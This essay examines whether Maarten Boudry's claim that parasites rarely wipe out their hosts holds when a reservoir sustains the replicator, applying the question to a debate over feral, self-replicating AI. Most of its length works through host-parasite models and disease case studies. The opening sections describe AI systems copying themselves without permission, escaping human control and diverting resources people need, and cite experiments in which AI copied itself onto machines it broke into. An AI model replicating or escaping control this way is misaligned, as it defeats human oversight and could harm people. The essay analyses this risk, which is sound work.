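# When a harmful replicator is sustained by a reservoir, does containment still work?

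## The claim that parasites rarely kill off their hosts, and the model behind it

Ecologists use the word "parasite" broadly, to include viruses, bacteria and fungi as well as worms and ticks. Parasites often kill individual hosts but seldom wipe out a whole host species. Ecologists have had a simple mathematical explanation for this since the late 1970s. As a parasite kills its hosts, infected animals meet fewer healthy ones, so each infection leads to fewer new infections, and the parasite dwindles while some hosts are still alive. This explanation depends on conditions that do not always hold, and some species have disappeared where those conditions were not met.

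In 2026 this idea from ecology came up in a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some researchers fear that AI systems will copy themselves between computers without permission, and that the copies will evolve. Such a system would be a replicator, meaning anything that makes copies of itself that can also copy themselves, such as a virus or a computer worm. The Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks this could well happen, but he doubts that it would be the end of the world, partly because parasites rarely kill off their hosts.

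### Boudry's exchange with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry

Boudry was responding to *Evolvable AI*, a paper that Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists, and Steels founded the AI laboratory at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution, meaning that the systems multiply, the copies differ in ways that they pass on, and the versions that multiply fastest become common. In their "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, as a farmer does with cattle. In their "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in the ecosystem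 scenario reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple digital organisms.

Boudry had already drawn nearly the same distinction. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), he and the philosopher Simon Friederich contrasted domesticated AI, whose copying and selection people control, with feral AI, which copies itself and undergoes selection without human supervision. Domesticated AI should stay obedient and useful because the people who breed it favour those traits. The test is whether people control reproduction. Boudry wrote in *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, an essay for the website Human Progress, that even house cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most roam unsupervised.

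Both camps agree that unsupervised evolution would be dangerous, but they disagree about how near it is. Müller and his co-authors pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. In that system, coding agents write modified versions of themselves and an archive keeps the promising ones. Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026; a version appeared in Quillette that May as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*) that the agents' success depends on tests of programming skill that people chose, so people still decide which agents have offspring. He seems right about that system, but the argument over freely downloadable models is more evenly balanced. Anyone can copy and modify them, and to Müller and his co-authors the result looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry answers that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops and dogs without any central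 plan, and both stayed domesticated.

The biologists' best objection is that farmers bred animals for milk or fur, which have little bearing on how easily the animals can be controlled, whereas AI companies select for cognitive ability, which may be exactly what a system needs to escape control. Boudry counters that chess programs have surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. That example is weaker than it seems, because a chess program can act only on a chessboard, while the systems under discussion write code and operate on networks.

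Boudry gave his reasons for staying calm even if an AI goes feral most compactly in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), which lists evolutionary precedents that he thinks worried readers should take seriously: parasites almost never kill off their host populations, viruses often become less lethal over time, and arms races rarely end with one side winning for good. These claims rest on different mechanisms, so any of them could fail alone, though people tend to treat them as one. The claim about extinction depends on population numbers and would hold even for a parasite that never evolved. The claim about viruses concerns how the parasite evolves, and the claim about arms races concerns how both sides adapt.

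Boudry's main evidence on arms races is malware. He argues that a new computer virus has a temporary advantage, but defenders update their tools long before every computer is infected, and decades of this have produced nothing truly catastrophic. He proposes handling feral AI the same way, by using docile, domesticated AI systems to hunt it down. The malware record is decent evidence about programs that people write and revise by hand, but weaker evidence about programs that revise themselves. Evolving AI could pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design, without waiting for lucky mutations. Steels called its potential speed "deeply alarming" in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Boudry does allow that the arms race could end in disaster if a feral AI improved itself so fast that it won before anyone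 responded. He considers this very implausible, again because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey. His argument therefore depends on the extinction claim more than its brief appearances suggest.

Boudry and Friederich conceded that superintelligent AI reproducing without supervision could pose a grave danger to human societies. Boudry also finds it plausible that some AI will go feral sooner or later, by accident or through malice. He expects it would be very hard to eradicate, because partly successful attempts favour whatever evades them. People have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox. Boudry backs a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but he denies that a release would be fatal.

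PNAS later published a condensed version of Boudry's objections, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered it in *Reply to Boudry*. They invoked the precautionary principle, arguing that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst that experts consider possible. They argued that people can judge increasingly complex AI only by its outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to test for. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which AI systems broke into machines and copied themselves there. Boudry objected that the precautionary principle ignores the benefits a society forgoes, and gave opposition to nuclear power as an example of caution that led to deaths. The reply does not discuss parasites, extinction or the outcome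 of arms races. Because it is a short letter answering a short commentary, this omission does not concede the point, but it left the biological claim unexamined.

### Whose extinction the claim is about

A host here is whatever a replicator needs to persist and make copies. The target is the population we want to protect. A reservoir is a host population or an environment that maintains the replicator and from which it reaches the target. If a virus infects only one species of rabbit, the rabbits are both host and target. The ancestors of the virus that causes COVID-19 circulated in bats and other animals, so bats were part of the reservoir and people were a target that the virus had not yet reached.

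When Boudry says that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, he has in mind cases like the rabbits. A feral AI agent would run on computers, so the hosts it needed to survive would be machines and whatever keeps them powered and connected. People would be its target. If the agent depended on people to keep the machines going, harming too many of them would harm the agent, and something like the rabbit case might apply. If it didn't, the biological precedent would be a reason to expect the computers to survive, but not the people.

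The worry in the PNAS paper is of this second kind. As the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarised it, AI systems and humanity draw on common resources, so an efficient self-replicating system will sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive. That is competition, and a competitor does not starve when its rival disappears. Boudry partly acknowledges this in a footnote, where he calls humans an exception to his rule because our ancestors drove several species of large animals to extinction in the late Pleistocene. He attributes those extinctions to a clever species meeting large, dumb ones, and adds that feral AI would also have to compete with benign AI. But the hunters could eat other food too, so their numbers did not have to fall when one kind of prey declined.

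### Why a parasite with a single host declines first

The standard model comes from Roy Anderson and Robert May's *Population biology of infectious diseases* (1979). Their model lets the number of hosts rise and fall with the disease. Earlier mathematical work on epidemics had mostly treated that number as fixed, which is reasonable for measles in a rich country but makes it impossible to study whether a disease can destroy a population.

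A stripped-down version, without recovery or immunity, needs four rates. Hosts give birth at rate b and die of ordinary causes at rate d. Infection adds an extra death rate a. The parasite passes between any given pair of animals, one infected and one not, at rate k. With X uninfected hosts and Y infected ones, there are X times Y such pairs, so new infections occur at rate kXY. The two populations then change as follows:

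Change in uninfected hosts per year = b(X + Y) − dX − kXY

Change in infected hosts per year = kXY − (d + a)Y

The term kXY makes this density-dependent transmission: each infected animal infects fewer others as hosts become scarce. The infected population grows when kX is larger than d + a and shrinks when kX is smaller. So the parasite declines whenever the number of uninfected hosts falls below

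(d + a) / k

Below the threshold, infected animals die faster than they can infect replacements. This happens however many animals are already infected, and it doesn't require the parasite to become less harmful.

This can also be put in terms of the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of new infections caused by one infected individual when nobody else is infected. An infected animal lives for 1/(d + a) years on average and infects kX others per year, so R0 is kX/(d + a). Here X is the whole population, since nobody else has the parasite yet. *How mathematical epidemiology became a field of biology*, a commentary on Anderson and May's later work, describes the same construction. An infection spreads if R0 is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Once an epidemic is under way, the same formula, with X as the current number of uninfected hosts, gives the number of new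 infections per infected animal, and the threshold is the point where that number equals 1.

Suppose an animal has a birth rate of 0.5 per year and a death rate of 0.3. Infection adds 1.5 to the death rate, and k is 0.018. The threshold is then 1.8/0.018, or 100 uninfected animals. In a herd of 1,000, the first infected animal would on average infect ten others before dying. An infected animal would on average infect three others when 300 uninfected animals are left, and 0.5 when 50 are left.

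Where does the population end up? Without the parasite it grows by 20 per cent a year, births minus ordinary deaths. For it to hold steady, deaths from infection must cancel that growth exactly, which happens when the infected share of the population is 0.2/1.5, or about 13 per cent. The other 87 per cent are uninfected, and they must number 100, because at any other number the parasite would be gaining or losing ground. That makes about 115 animals in all, some 15 of them infected. (If the extra death rate were below 0.2 the parasite could not stop the herd from growing.)

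In this model, a deadlier parasite can reduce the herd less. If the extra death rate rises tenfold, to 15 per year, infected animals die in little more than three weeks and have less time to infect others. The threshold rises to 850 and the herd settles at about 860. If the rate is lowered to 0.5, the herd settles at about 74, close to the lowest level any extra death rate can produce with these figures. Anderson and May also found, in their own equations, that diseases of intermediate severity depress a host population most.

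Anderson and May tested the theory on old experiments in which Greenwood and colleagues had infected laboratory mice with the bacterium *Pasteurella muris* and added healthy mice at a steady rate. At six new mice a day, a colony would have grown to about 1,000 without the disease, but the fitted equation gives a little over 200 with it. Anderson and May fitted two of the rates to the final colony sizes, then predicted how the colonies would grow over time without adjusting anything further. The predictions matched the records well. Results for a mousepox virus were similarly good.

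The experiments are good evidence that disease can hold a population far below its natural level, but weaker evidence for the threshold. Anderson and May calculated that the bacterium would die out if fewer than 0.11 mice a day entered the colony, equivalent to a population of about 19, but the lowest rate in the experiments was 0.33. The experimenters also adjusted the cage space to keep the mice at a constant density, so the experiments didn't show how transmission changes when animals are more sparsely spread across a landscape.

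### How often disease has ended a species

The field record seems to support Boudry. McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024), in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, cite a survey in which Smith and colleagues could attribute only 31 of 833 recorded plant and animal extinctions, just under 4 per cent, to infectious disease.

McCallum and colleagues think the figure understates the role of disease, mostly for practical reasons. Pathogens are small and easy to miss. Few wild species have had their health monitored, and often nobody knows what a healthy population looked like. Disease also tends to occur alongside habitat loss or an invasive predator, which are far easier to see, and most of the evidence disappears with the species. MacPhee and Greenwood (2013) explain in *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* that the usual proof that a microbe causes a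 disease is to isolate it and show that it makes a healthy animal ill, which is impossible with an extinct host. Researchers can look for the microbe's DNA in museum specimens, but there is normally much less of it than of the host's DNA, and both decay. The investigation of two rat species that vanished from Christmas Island was possible only because visiting naturalists had recorded what they saw and museums held specimens from around the time of the die-off. As of 2013, MacPhee and Greenwood knew of no other study that met a reasonable standard of proof for disease as the main cause of a mammal's extinction.

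Surveys can also overstate the role of disease. MacPhee and Greenwood note that Smith and colleagues also examined 223 critically endangered species supposedly threatened by disease, and found no conclusive evidence of that threat for the overwhelming majority. The role of disease in some of the 31 extinctions may be doubtful too, but the count still looks too low. McCallum and colleagues attribute more than 70 extinctions to chytridiomycosis, a fungal disease of amphibians, which is over twice the total in the older survey.

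Even a corrected percentage would bear only indirectly on Boudry's claim, because it measures the share of extinctions that involved disease, whereas he is talking about the share of parasites that exterminate a host. There are so many parasites that the second share must be tiny whatever the true count of extinctions, and in this sense he is plainly right. It is less clear that this should reassure anyone about a new replicator. Long-established parasites are a filtered sample, because a parasite that destroyed its only host also destroyed itself and probably left no trace. McCallum and colleagues stress that pathogens can be especially severe in hosts with no evolutionary experience of them, and feral AI would be new to everyone.

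### Where the model stops applying

Ecologists have long known that the rule comes from one kind of model. In *Mechanisms of disease‐induced extinction*, De Castro and Bolker (2005) observe that in the simplest models, which assume a specialist parasite and density-dependent transmission, the parasite always dies out before its host. They then review how disease can still drive a population extinct. The three mechanisms that matter most here are chance in small populations, transmission that does not depend on density, and reservoirs.

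The worked example clearly shows the role of chance. The herd eventually settles at 115 animals, but it may fall much lower on the way. If it starts with 1,000 healthy animals and one infected one, the epidemic sweeps through nearly the whole herd, which falls to about 46 before it recovers. A few years later, the number of infected animals in the equations drops below one. In a real herd, that would mean the parasite had died out, so the example so far fits the claim that parasites rarely kill off their hosts.

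That calculation assumes that infected animals breed as often as healthy ones. If they do not breed at all, the threshold is still 100, but the number of healthy animals in the model drops to about 0.04 before rising again. A real herd could not recover from that. It could survive a milder epidemic, such as one starting from 300 animals, where the low point is about 15. The rule describes the balance between parasite and host after their numbers have settled, and a severe first epidemic may wipe out the host before that happens.

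The threshold is always above zero in the model, but it can also be very low. If the parasite passed between animals ten times as easily, the threshold in the example would be 10 and the herd would settle at 11 or 12. At such numbers luck matters a great deal. Suppose the parasite disappeared when five animals were left, and each animal went on breeding at 0.5 and dying at 0.3 per year. The chance that all five family lines would still fail is 0.3/0.5 multiplied by itself five times, or about 8 per cent. With ten animals it is 0.6 per cent. Real animals fare worse, because a hard winter hits all of them at once and they need to find mates. MacPhee and Greenwood put the smallest viable population at very roughly 50 to 500 individuals. Boldin and Kisdi (2016) point out that in models with density-dependent transmission the host typically does not go extinct, but it can if animals do worse when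 there are few of them, which ecologists call an Allee effect.

The extinction of *Partula turgida*, a land snail from French Polynesia, fits this description. It is one of the very few extinctions that McCallum and colleagues attribute to an infection beyond doubt. An introduced predatory snail had eliminated the species in the wild, and a microscopic parasite then killed the last known individuals in a captive colony at London Zoo. MacPhee and Greenwood remark that such a small group might have died out from other causes anyway. Small populations are also one reason so many extinctions from disease have occurred on islands.

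In other cases transmission does not slow down as hosts become scarce. Animals look for mates however few of them remain, so a sexually transmitted infection can keep spreading in a sparse population. Insects that carry a disease may likewise seek out the last hosts. Ecologists call transmission frequency-dependent when it depends on the share of hosts infected rather than the number of hosts. A parasite that can spread among 1,000 animals can then also spread among 20, because there is no threshold population size below which it stops spreading.

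A reservoir removes the protection in a different way. The parasite persists in animals that tolerate it, or in soil or water, and keeps infecting the vulnerable species however rare that species becomes. In the worked example, the 15 infected animals were the only source of new infections, so the threat ended when they died out. A reservoir supplies new infections from outside, and the number of vulnerable animals left has little effect on that supply. *Community Epidemiology Framework for Classifying Disease Threats* singles out pathogens with reservoirs as a particular concern for this reason. De Castro and Bolker compared the theory with field studies and found that the factors cited most often were reservoirs and populations that were small before the disease arrived.

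Specialists who accept the rule tend to state it with this limit. In *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* (2006), a paper on a contagious cancer that threatens the Tasmanian devil, ecologists wrote that they knew of no pathogen confined to one host species that had driven that species to extinction. Disease had wiped out some species, but the pathogen usually had at least one other host, which it barely harmed.

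## How a reservoir lets a pathogen drive a species to extinction

Adding one term to the single-host model shows how much infection from a reservoir it takes to drive a species to extinction. With the figures used so far, the amount is fairly small.

### How much outside infection is enough

The force of infection is the rate at which an uninfected individual becomes infected. Without a reservoir it equals kY, so it falls to zero as infected animals disappear. Suppose that a reservoir adds a constant rate L. The herd then changes as follows:

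Change in uninfected hosts per year = b(X + Y) − dX − kXY − LX

Change in infected hosts per year = kXY + LX − (d + a)Y

When the herd is very small, Y is tiny and kXY hardly matters beside LX. It is then enough to follow one newborn animal through its life. The animal stops being uninfected either by dying, at rate d, or by catching the infection, at rate L. It therefore stays uninfected for 1/(d + L) years on average and has b/(d + L) young in that time. The chance that it catches the infection before dying of something else is L/(d + L). If it does, it lives another 1/(d + a) years on average and has b/(d + a) more young. The herd shrinks if the expected total is below one:

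b/(d + L) + [L/(d + L)] × [b/(d + a)] < 1

Solving for L gives the limit:

L > (b − d)(d + a) / (d + a − b)

This holds only if d + a is greater than b. Otherwise infected animals have enough young to replace themselves, and no amount of infection can wipe out the herd.

For the same animal as before, with a birth rate of 0.5, an ordinary death rate of 0.3 and an extra death rate from infection of 1.5, the limit is 0.2 × 1.8/1.3, or about 0.28 per year. At that rate the reservoir infects about 24 per cent of uninfected animals in a year, and at any higher rate the herd dies out.

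The single-host herd settled at this same force of infection. With k at 0.018, its 15 infected animals exposed each healthy one to a risk of about 0.28 per year. That risk would have fallen if the herd had shrunk further, but a reservoir keeps it at 0.28 even when only ten animals are left.

A weaker reservoir also does damage, because its infections add to those that pass within the herd:

| Infection rate from the reservoir (per year) | Share of uninfected animals it infects in a year | Size at which the herd settles |
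|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 115 |
| 0.10 | 10% | 74 |
| 0.20 | 18% | 32 |
| 0.25 | 22% | 11 |
| Above 0.28 | Over 24% | Extinction |

One hard winter could wipe out a herd of 11, so in practice the danger begins well below the limit. Above the limit, the decline may be slow. At a rate of 0.5, the reservoir infects about 39 per cent of healthy animals a year. A herd of 50 shrinks by roughly a quarter in a year, partly because its members also infect one another. They do so less as the herd gets smaller, but infection from the reservoir alone still shrinks it by about 14 per cent a year.

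With a reservoir, deadlier diseases are more dangerous to the target species, which reverses the single-host result. Raising the extra death rate to 15 spared most of the single-host herd, but with a reservoir it lowers the limit from 0.28 to 0.21. A milder disease, with an extra death rate of 0.5, causes extinction only at a rate of 0.53, which means infecting about 41 per cent of healthy animals a year. There is also little reason to expect the pathogen to become milder in the target over time. If most of its transmission happens in the reservoir, killing target animals barely reduces its spread.

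Relaxing the formula's assumptions can raise or lower the limit. The formula assumes that infected animals never recover and that they breed as often as healthy ones. If they didn't breed at all, the limit would drop to 0.2, or 18 per cent a year. If instead half of them recovered and could then catch the disease again, the limit would double to 0.55. Lasting immunity would raise it further. The formula also assumes that every animal faces the same exposure, that the target doesn't evolve resistance, and that the reservoir stays the same size as the target declines. Species that have survived a disease with a reservoir often seem to have survived because one of these assumptions was false.

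Andy Fenton and Amy Pedersen derived nearly the same limit in *Community Epidemiology Framework for Classifying Disease Threats*. Their version leaves out ordinary deaths of healthy animals, so it matches the formula above when d is zero. In their equations, the rate of spread within the target has no effect on whether the target dies out. They also simulated births, deaths and infections as chance events, with 100 runs for each combination of rates. In these simulations, rapid spread within the target could also cause extinction, but repeated exposure from the reservoir was enough to cause it even when the disease hardly spread within the target. They warned that regular exposure from a reservoir can make a disease look self-sustaining in a population that could not maintain it alone.

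Lafferty and Holt (2003) compared the two situations in *How should environmental stress affect the population dynamics of disease?* They simulated populations under growing stress, such as pollution, that made animals easier to infect and reduced their numbers. When infection came only from within the population, severe stress eliminated the disease in 95 per cent of cases, and the disease hastened the host's extinction in only four of 100,000 runs. When infection came from a constant outside source, hosts went extinct in 15 per cent of runs at high stress. The percentages are only illustrative, because the parameters were random numbers and not measurements of real species, but the contrast between the two cases is large and comes from replacing one term in the equations.

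### Frogs and the chytrid fungus

The best-studied real case is chytridiomycosis, a skin disease of amphibians caused by the fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, or Bd. Bd disrupts the balance of salts and water that a frog maintains through its skin, until the frog's heart fails. Genetic work that McCallum and colleagues cite traces the fungus to the Korean peninsula, from which the amphibian trade carried it around the world over the past century.

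Bd can persist in several ways while a vulnerable species becomes rare. Some amphibians carry it without falling ill, and *Reservoir frogs* tracks infection in robber frogs on the Caribbean islands of Dominica and Montserrat. In most affected species, tadpoles can carry the fungus without dying of it. *Over-Wintering Tadpoles of Mixophyes fasciolatus Act as Reservoir Host for Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* describes an Australian example. The fungus also releases swimming spores, so a frog can catch it from water without meeting another frog, though biologists disagree about how long the spores survive there.

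The first researchers to see the frog die-offs did not know the cause. In *Witnessing extinction in real time*, a biologist describes returning to a protected site in Central America in December 1996 and finding dozens of dead or dying frogs over a few weeks, in intact habitat and good weather. *Endemic Infection of the Amphibian Chytrid Fungus in a Frog Community Post-Decline* (Retallick, McCallum and Speare, 2004) describes how at least 14 frog species vanished or declined severely in undisturbed rainforest streams in Queensland. The losses began in one mountain region in 1979, in a second in 1985 and in a third in 1990. A spreading infection explains this pattern much better than habitat loss does.

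None of this shows that a reservoir kept infecting the last survivors. The closest evidence comes from a study of Darwin's frog, a small forest species in Chile. For *Cryptic disease-induced mortality may cause host extinction* (2017), Valenzuela-Sánchez, Schmidt and colleagues spent two years catching, photographing and releasing 723 frogs in eight populations. Four of the populations carried the fungus, but only about 9 per cent of their frogs ever tested positive. The team found no dead frogs. Researchers doing an ordinary survey would probably have concluded that the disease was under control.

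But infected frogs were evidently dying unseen. Of 30 infected frogs, the team recaptured only two, when chance alone would have produced roughly nine to 19. Valenzuela-Sánchez and colleagues estimated the yearly chance of infection at about 15 per cent for adults and 27 per cent for juveniles. Adjusting for frogs that caught the fungus and died between visits roughly doubled both figures. These rates are in the same range as the 24 per cent in the worked example, although the frogs breed and die at different rates from the herd in that example. In the team's model, where the chance of infection stayed constant however few frogs remained, an infected population shrank by an average of 23 per cent a year. In the median run, it fell below two frogs by year 17.

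The model assumed a constant risk of infection. This is reasonable because Darwin's frogs move only a few metres from year to year and live at low densities, so they probably infect one another rarely. The risk was also similar in four populations of different sizes and densities. Other frogs are the likely reservoir, but the evidence is thin. One neighbouring species tested positive at two of the four infected sites, and the team found no other amphibians at a third. The forecast is also uncertain. Estimates of yearly population change ranged from a fall of 49 per cent to a rise of 13 per cent, and in the model the same populations shrank by about 7 per cent a year even without the fungus. The disease therefore probably speeds up the decline, but it may not be the only cause.

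In *Host density has limited effects on pathogen invasion*, Wilber, Knapp and colleagues used a much larger dataset, from surveys of 956 lakes and ponds in California's Sierra Nevada between 2004 and 2019, to test whether scarcity protects frogs from Bd. Small experiments had shown that the fungus spreads faster among these frogs when they are crowded, so the researchers expected dense populations to suffer more outbreaks and steeper declines. They found that density had little effect on either. Summer temperature, winter severity and the presence of reservoirs predicted the outcome better. The tadpoles of these frogs can live for up to three years and tolerate infection, so a lake may keep its fungus long after most of the adults have died.

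Density does matter in some places. In *Dynamics of Chytridiomycosis during the Breeding Season in an Australian Alpine Amphibian*, Brannelly, Hunter and colleagues (2015) followed two populations of alpine tree frogs. Infection was about three and a half times as common at the denser site, which had 90 times as many frogs for its area, so even here infection differed far less than density did. Little more can be concluded from comparing two sites, since they may have differed in other ways.

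Tolerant tadpoles can also help their own species. In *Assessing host extinction risk following exposure to Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, Louca, Lampo and Doebeli (2014) simulated a frog population of tadpoles and adults. Once the supply of spores from outside the population passed a certain size, extinction was almost certain. Without any outside supply, the population died out in 25 per cent of runs if tadpoles suffered from the disease and in 21 per cent if they tolerated it. Tolerant tadpoles spread the fungus, but they also survived to replace the adults that it killed. The difference is small, and the model used very wide ranges of values. In the Sierra Nevada surveys, however, Wilber and colleagues never saw a population recover once only tadpoles were left.

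### How many amphibians the fungus has destroyed

The usual figures come from *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (Scheele and colleagues, 2019), which linked chytridiomycosis to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species over half a century. Of these, 90 were confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had lost more than 90 per cent of their numbers. McCallum and colleagues give more than 70 extinctions and about 500 endangered species. They cite Scheele's group, so their extinction figure looks like a more cautious statement of the same count rather than an independent one.

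Lambert, Womack and colleagues disputed the total in a 2020 comment on the paper. They accepted that the disease causes declines but called the data and methods behind the figure of 501 species "deficient". They said it was still unknown how many species, and which ones, the disease had affected. Scheele, Garner and colleagues (2020) replied that this critique took too narrow a view of the evidence, and they stood by the number.

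The critics have a point about individual species. *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species* (Heard, Smith and Ripp, 2011) reports that researchers had confirmed illness caused by Bd in only 14 per cent of the amphibian species that the Red List, the main international register of threatened species, described as at risk from the disease. For the rest, assessors had mostly listed the disease as a precaution. But many of the declines happened before anyone knew the fungus existed, so counting only species with a confirmed diagnosis would undercount the losses. Even if the true number of extinctions is well below 90, chytridiomycosis would still be the worst wildlife disease on record. The evidence about the role of reservoirs is weaker, because for most of the lost species nobody observed where the final infections came from.

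Scheele and colleagues found signs of recovery in 12 per cent of the species that had declined, while 39 per cent were still declining. In the Sierra Nevada, some populations are growing again although the fungus is still present. In *Mechanisms underlying host persistence following amphibian disease emergence determine appropriate management strategies*, Brannelly, McCallum and colleagues (2021) reviewed the possible reasons and concluded that for most species nobody knows which one applies.

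There is decent evidence that a few species have evolved resistance. In Panama, skin secretions from frogs caught after the declines inhibited the fungus Bd better than secretions from frogs caught before. Researchers also raised alpine tree frogs from eggs in the laboratory, away from the disease, and then infected them. Frogs from a population that had lived with Bd for more than 20 years survived longer than frogs from a population that had never been exposed to it. Other species may survive by breeding more, or by living in warm places, since the fungus grows poorly above about 26°C. Darwin's frogs have little scope to breed more, because the males carry the young inside their bodies, and if a male dies while carrying young, they die too.

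*Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* reviews models in which evolution can save a population only if the disease kills enough animals to favour resistant ones, but not so many that the population disappears first. A species that saves itself by evolving tolerance rather than resistance could become a reservoir that endangers others. A resistant frog limits the growth of the fungus on its skin and so sheds fewer spores, whereas a tolerant frog carries as much fungus as an unadapted one but suffers less from it.

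A related fungus, *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans*, has caused a similar collapse in European fire salamanders. It accounts for only one of the 501 declining species in Scheele's count, but its reservoirs are better documented than those of most Bd outbreaks. *Drivers of salamander extirpation mediated by Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans* (Stegen et al., 2017) followed an infected population in Belgium for two years. The population collapsed quickly and showed no sign of recovery, and the survivors were no more resistant than the animals that had died. Laboratory experiments showed that the fungus makes a second, tougher kind of spore, remains infectious in water and soil, and can live on frogs and on less vulnerable newts and salamanders. This is close to the situation in the formula, with a lethal infection, almost no recovery and several outside sources. However, the field evidence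 covers a single population, and fire salamanders survive elsewhere.

### The rats of Christmas Island

Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, had two native rat species, Maclear's rat and the bulldog rat. People began mining the island's phosphate in the late nineteenth century, and in 1899 a ship accidentally brought black rats. Within five years the native rats were declining steeply. Visiting naturalists saw the normally nocturnal rats wandering in daylight, and a parasitologist found trypanosomes, single-celled blood parasites, in some of them. By 1908 both species seemed to be gone.

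Black rats commonly carry a trypanosome called *Trypanosoma lewisi*, which made them the obvious reservoir. As MacPhee and Greenwood describe, Wyatt and colleagues (2008) tested this a century later by extracting DNA from museum skins. They found the parasite's DNA in black rats and in Maclear's rats from after 1899, but not in native rats from before that year. The specimens that earlier naturalists had taken for crosses between black and native rats all turned out to be black rats, which ruled out the possibility that the native species had survived through interbreeding.

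The timing fits disease well, but nobody knows whether the bulldog rat ever caught the parasite, because every available specimen dates from before the black rats arrived. Black rats may also have competed with the native rats for food or nesting places, and museum DNA cannot separate the effects of competition and disease because the black rats and the parasite came on the same ship. The reports of sick animals are the best reason to favour disease, since competition alone would not make nocturnal rats stagger about by day.

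MacPhee and Greenwood treat the rats as a possible example of a "perfect storm". MacPhee and Marx had earlier listed three features a disease would need to exterminate a species: a carrier species that tolerates it, the ability to infect all the critical age groups, and a death rate of 50 to 75 per cent. With such a carrier, the disease could return year after year until too few animals were left. This is broadly consistent with the formula, although under the formula repeated large outbreaks do not seem necessary. With an extra death rate of 0.5, about 63 per cent of infected animals die of the disease, and infecting a steady 41 per cent of the healthy animals each year is enough to cause extinction.

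### Hawaiian birds above the malaria line

At least 12 species of Hawaiian land birds disappeared around the end of the nineteenth century. McCallum and colleagues consider avian malaria a likely main cause. A mosquito that reached the islands as early as 1826 carries the malaria parasite, *Plasmodium relictum*, between birds. Any bird species that survives infection can act as the reservoir. The same mosquito spreads avian pox, a viral disease that has also done serious harm.

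The strongest evidence is where the surviving birds live. Honeycreepers, a group of native finches, were once common in the lowlands, but several of the remaining species now live only high in the mountains, where it is too cold for the mosquitoes or the malaria they carry. In the formula, L is close to zero at the top of the mountain and above the limit at the bottom, so a population can maintain itself at the top while birds of the same species die out lower down.

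MacPhee and Greenwood point out that nobody observed the original epidemics, which they place in the early nineteenth century, when the mosquito arrived. McCallum and colleagues link the extinctions to the first detection of malaria on the islands, which came decades later. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless pox came first or malaria went unnoticed for a long time. Deforestation and invasive competitors have also harmed the birds, and researchers cannot test whether the lost species were vulnerable to malaria. But the refuges show that disease now restricts where the survivors can live, so it probably helped to eliminate species that had no high ground to retreat to.

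Smith and colleagues listed 18 cases in which disease had helped to eliminate a bird species or a local population, and 16 of them were in Hawaii. There is very little evidence of disease exterminating birds anywhere else.

### Bats and the fungus in their caves

The fungus *Pseudogymnoascus destructans* causes white-nose syndrome in hibernating bats. Since the disease was discovered in North America in 2006, it has wiped out several bat species locally or across whole regions. The cave is the reservoir, because the fungus can survive there without bats. A returning bat can therefore catch it even if few others have come back to hibernate. McCallum and colleagues conclude that transmission depends only weakly on how many bats there are.

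Infected robber frogs, a tolerant species, go on producing spores indefinitely, but fungus on a cave wall may gradually die off if no bats replenish it. The force of infection would then decline after a delay. Louca and colleagues found in their frog model that long-lived spores could still drive the host to extinction before the infection faded. A population that survived the delay could recover, which can't happen in the formula because L is constant. The bats' prospects therefore depend heavily on how long the fungus lasts in an empty cave.

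Some bat populations persist with the fungus present. Their survival seems to depend on the cave's temperature and humidity and on traits of the bats, though researchers are still working out how these factors combine. A cave with favorable conditions is a second kind of refuge, like the Hawaiian mountains but much smaller, so bats in two caves in the same region can face quite different risks. So far the disease has caused regional collapses but no confirmed extinction of an entire bat species, so it is weaker evidence than the frogs that a reservoir can drive a species to extinction.

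### Small, isolated and unexposed populations

Nearly all the species that died out in these cases had other disadvantages. The rats and the honeycreepers lived on islands, where populations are small and people often introduce new animals along with their diseases. Among frogs, Scheele and colleagues found that the fungus most harmed species with small ranges, in wet climates and at high elevations. A small population can disappear by chance even when the infection rate is below the limit, as the herd of 11 shows. So when a rare frog species with an infected neighbour dies out, it is hard to say whether the reservoir would have been enough to wipe out a common one.

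Researchers compared many populations of Darwin's frogs, and many frog populations in the Sierra Nevada lakes, and in both cases found that the risk or severity of disease did not depend much on how many frogs there were. This is some evidence for the mechanism itself, separate from the risk that a small population dies out by chance. Chytridiomycosis and white-nose syndrome have also spread across continents, so the host does not have to live on an island. But the frogs of a single mountain range are isolated in much the same way as the rats of a single island, and many of the lost amphibians lived in such places.

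Lack of previous exposure may matter even more. In each case people had, or probably had, brought together a pathogen and hosts that had never encountered it. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between European and American bats. European bats appear to have lived with the white-nose fungus for millennia, in caves that can harbour it just as American ones do, and they have not collapsed. In the formula, this happens when infection adds so few deaths that d + a stays below b. Even a permanent reservoir that infects every animal then cannot cause extinction. The European bats alive today descend from those that survived the fungus when it was new, and nobody knows how many populations or species died out.

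## When infection does not slow as hosts become scarce

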